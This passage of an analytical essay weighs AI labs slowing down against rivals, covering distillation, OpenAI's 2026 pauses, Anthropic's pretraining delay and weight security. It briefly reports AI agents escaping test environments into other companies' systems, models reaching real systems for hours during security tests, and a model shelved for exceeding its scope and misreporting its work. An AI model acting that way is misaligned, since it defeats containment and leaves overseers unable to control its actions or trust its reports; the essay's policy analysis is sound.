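Economists have studied the same question for pollution. Michael Hoel's *Global Environmental Problems* (1991) models a country that cuts its emissions by more than its own interest requires, perhaps to set a good example. In the model, other countries may respond by emitting more, which cancels part of the cut.

For example, say two countries each emit 10 units. One more unit brings a country a benefit of 30 minus its own emissions, and does it harm equal to the two countries' total emissions. At 10 units each, the benefit and harm are both 20, so neither country wants to change. If one country cuts its emissions to 6, the total falls to 16, and one more unit would bring the other country a benefit of 20 and harm of only 16. The other country then increases its emissions to 12, where benefit and harm are equal again at 18. The first country has cut 4 units, but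 the total has fallen by only 2. With four other countries instead of one, the others would add back 3.2 of the 4 units.

Hoel also found that if countries are going to negotiate, one country's unilateral cut can leave total emissions higher than if that country had acted in its own interest until then. The cut changes what each side can expect without a deal, and a country that will cut its emissions anyway has less to bargain with.

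An AI follower may reason like the second country. If the leader's caution makes a disaster less likely, the follower can take more risk itself and face no more danger than before. It may also gain the customers who would have bought the delayed model. And the leader can't offer a concession in exchange for its rivals' restraint if it has already made that concession on its own, which is an argument for the conditional promises discussed earlier.

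AI developers differ from Hoel's countries in other ways. They hurry partly because their rivals do, whereas a country burns coal mainly because coal is useful. If the leader slows down, a follower has less to fear and may slow down too, although in Gan's model this depends on the size of the prize and the number of labs. Rivals also learn something about the danger if the leader has seen it first and slows down despite what it stands to lose.

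Anthropic seems unlikely to free up chips for its rivals by slowing down. A leader that rented fewer chips could leave more for others, just as coal gets cheaper for everyone else when one country burns less. But Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic must pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. During a delay, it would use those chips for something else or pay for them to stand idle.

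### Followers that depend on the leader

Some followers have to slow down when the leader does, because they rely on its work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist drafting in another's slipstream. These developers train on the answers of American models (distillation), copy methods that American companies have already proven, and buy training data months later at a much lower price.

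ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without distillation. The second figure starts from an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should be worth a lead of about 13 months. Distillation closes roughly half of that gap.

Delaying releases may therefore hardly change the gap between American companies and their Chinese rivals. If distillation is worth six months of progress and American companies hold their models back for six months longer, their rivals lose about six months of fresh models to learn from.

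A limit on computing power would shorten the lead more, but not in proportion to the computing power given up. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. American companies that gave up half their computing power would therefore lose about three months of their lead over China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reached a similar conclusion in November 2025. It put the American advantage in computing power at one to two years and argued that safety rules would reduce it too little to matter.

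These estimates are uncertain because evidence on distillation is scarce, as ChinaTalk admits, and because American companies have begun to block distillation. Anthropic says its early evidence suggests a fall of 90–99% in the data that distillers collect. If that lasts, Chinese developers will be further behind, but delaying a release will slow them down less. They have probably benefited most from American models in agentic coding, where they are also closest to the American companies, and coding is the skill that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

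The argument also works better for countries than for companies, because Anthropic and OpenAI have no such lead over each other. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to begin with domestic regulation, before any international agreement. Under a national rule, American companies would all slow down together, so none would lose its place to another, and the slowdown would reduce only the country's lead over China.

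### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026 the two leading companies both slowed parts of their work, starting with OpenAI. On 7 August it said it would slow development of GPT-6 Astra until it had the safeguards its Preparedness Framework required. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI was responding to what the model might be able to do.

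In August, OpenAI announced that it had also responded to the attack by stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. Smaller training runs, tests, and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

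OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the runs it held back longest were for future versions of Astra, so although the pause looks very short, most of its cost would have fallen on later models.

That autumn OpenAI again stopped training its most capable systems. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) calls this pause brief, but says that by 17 November the company had "only recently" resumed, after cutting off the models' internet access. In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

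OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. The new model's high rankings show that the company had not fallen far behind, but it may have lost sales while customers waited for GPT-6.2. Zvi thought Anthropic clearly had the best model on the market during that time.

These pauses are evidence that a leading developer can stop for weeks and stay near the front. They are weaker evidence that it would act against its own interests, because a developer whose agents have broken out of their test environment and into other companies' systems has to find out how they did it, if only to avoid lawsuits.

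### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic announced three separate measures on 30 November, which some reports conflated. It had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. It had paused the general release of some new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, were good enough. It had also restricted its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage on the second and third measures, in which Amodei does not name the models or say when they will be released.

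The first measure delayed the start of a training run and did not interrupt one already under way. It also predated the announcement. Anthropic had disclosed in its pre-IPO filing in October that it had put off pretraining for more than a month. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic said in the filing that it did so to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft. The November essay added a second reason, better alignment.

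The same filing described an accident in which four of Anthropic's models reached real computer systems during security tests because somebody had left the test environment connected to the internet. The sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours. The company then suspended some of these tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. Amodei says the pretraining delay was unrelated to any incident.

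| | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models for release; the largest run until 28 August | Smaller runs, tests, customer products | Stronger containment and monitoring |
| OpenAI, autumn | Training of its most capable systems; release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Existing products | GPT-6.1 did not reliably stay within its instructions |
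| Anthropic, November to January | Start of pretraining for the next model | Smaller research runs, customer products | Security of weights; alignment |
| Anthropic, by November | General release of some new models; full internal use of one | Sale of Fable 5.2 and access to Mythos 5.2 | Misuse classifiers and monitoring not yet good enough |

Anthropic also moved staff to safety and security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that they came mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), and that the next group included senior technical leaders. If these people stay in their new jobs after January, their absence could slow the company's capabilities work for longer than the six-week delay does.

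Zvi takes the October filing to mean that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down further only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also told investors in the filing that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its AI research. A six-week delay fits with that plan because the company can recover from it, but a six-month delay would not.

### What the other developers did

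In September, rivals' chief executives had supported the idea of a slowdown. Alberto assumed the governments' rejection would be enough to stop it, and the companies' conduct that autumn gave him no reason to change his mind.

Google, Meta and Baidu all released models that autumn, though Zvi mentions that Google was still evaluating a model called Argon after Anthropic's filing. xAI is not known to have delayed a training run because of Amodei's call. ChinaTalk cites a September campaign in which Alibaba used 151 million exchanges to extract an American model's skills in software engineering and long tasks.

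OpenAI answered Anthropic's November essay within hours by proposing limits on superintelligence, but it did not offer a delay of its own. It had already resumed training.

This doesn't prove that rivals sped up because the leaders had slowed down. A model released in October has usually been in training for months, so if a company decided in December to match Anthropic's delay, its releases wouldn't reflect that decision until well into 2027. So far, we know only that no rival has publicly matched the delay.

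Anthropic and OpenAI each lost less ground to the other because both slowed down, though they probably didn't plan it that way. If OpenAI's autumn pause set it back four weeks and Anthropic's delay sets it back six, Anthropic loses only two weeks relative to OpenAI. Google, which announced no such pause, gains on both.

### Whether Anthropic gave anything up

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. A company could announce a delay when its chips had arrived late or its data was not ready.

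The filing is the best evidence against this doubt. Because a false statement to investors can bring lawsuits, the blog accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. The filing also described the delay as a business risk at a time when the company had every reason to look strong. It doesn't show how long the delay is or whether safety was the only cause. Embedded evaluators could check both if Anthropic showed them its earlier plans.

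Customers noticed little. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, but products on sale that month came from earlier training runs. The effects of starting a run late should appear later, when the next model arrives after a rival's or earns less because it leads for a shorter time. We can't yet tell whether that will happen.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, WPXI reported, but the rise is poor evidence of whether the delay was expensive. MSCI, the index company, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track them had to buy the shares. Investors had also known since October about a delay of more than a month, and would already have allowed for it.

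Tech Trenches also compares the delay with the four months that Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public. Four months is longer, but Anthropic could still use Mythos for research, whereas nobody can use a model that the company has not begun to train.

The delay may have been good for Anthropic. Better security protects its most valuable property, and better classifiers make it less likely that the government will force a model off the market, as it did in June. The public gains from a real precaution whatever the motive, but the motive matters more to rivals. If they think Anthropic acted out of self-interest, they will learn little about how much it would sacrifice to make the industry safer. But they may also decide that the same precautions would benefit them too, and adopt them without needing an example or an agreement.

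### Protecting the weights

A leader can lose its lead overnight if someone steals its model weights. The thief can also remove the model's safeguards and can't be made to give the copy back. So although delaying to improve security shortens the lead, some of that time also helps protect it.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on who might get the weights. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a six-week delay cuts the chance of theft from 30% to 5%, and that a theft eliminates the lead over whoever receives the weights.

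| Receiver is behind by | Expected lead without the delay | Expected lead with the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 8.4 weeks | 5.7 weeks |
| 30 weeks | 21 weeks | 22.8 weeks |

Against a close rival, the delay loses the leader more of its lead than it protects. Against a developer seven months behind, which is roughly where Chinese developers are, the delay is worthwhile even if the leader cares only about staying ahead. Amodei can therefore consistently want both a six-week delay and a continued American lead. The calculation leaves out the danger to the public from a stolen model without safeguards. Including it would strengthen the case for security in both rows.

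Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more of its research into similar ones. It is replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. It also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That figure doesn't measure how many problems remain, and no outsider has published a measure of how hard the weights are to steal now.

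Delaying the start of pretraining is better than delaying the release months later, because the weights need protection as soon as they exist.

Amodei said the number of problems was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. If so, Anthropic's rivals have similar security holes. A government that can't break into the leader's systems may find it easier to steal a model from a company two months behind, which would put the government only two months behind the leader. Even with perfect security, the leader is only as far ahead of a thief as it is ahead of the best model the thief can steal, so it has a selfish reason to help the rivals close behind it improve their security.
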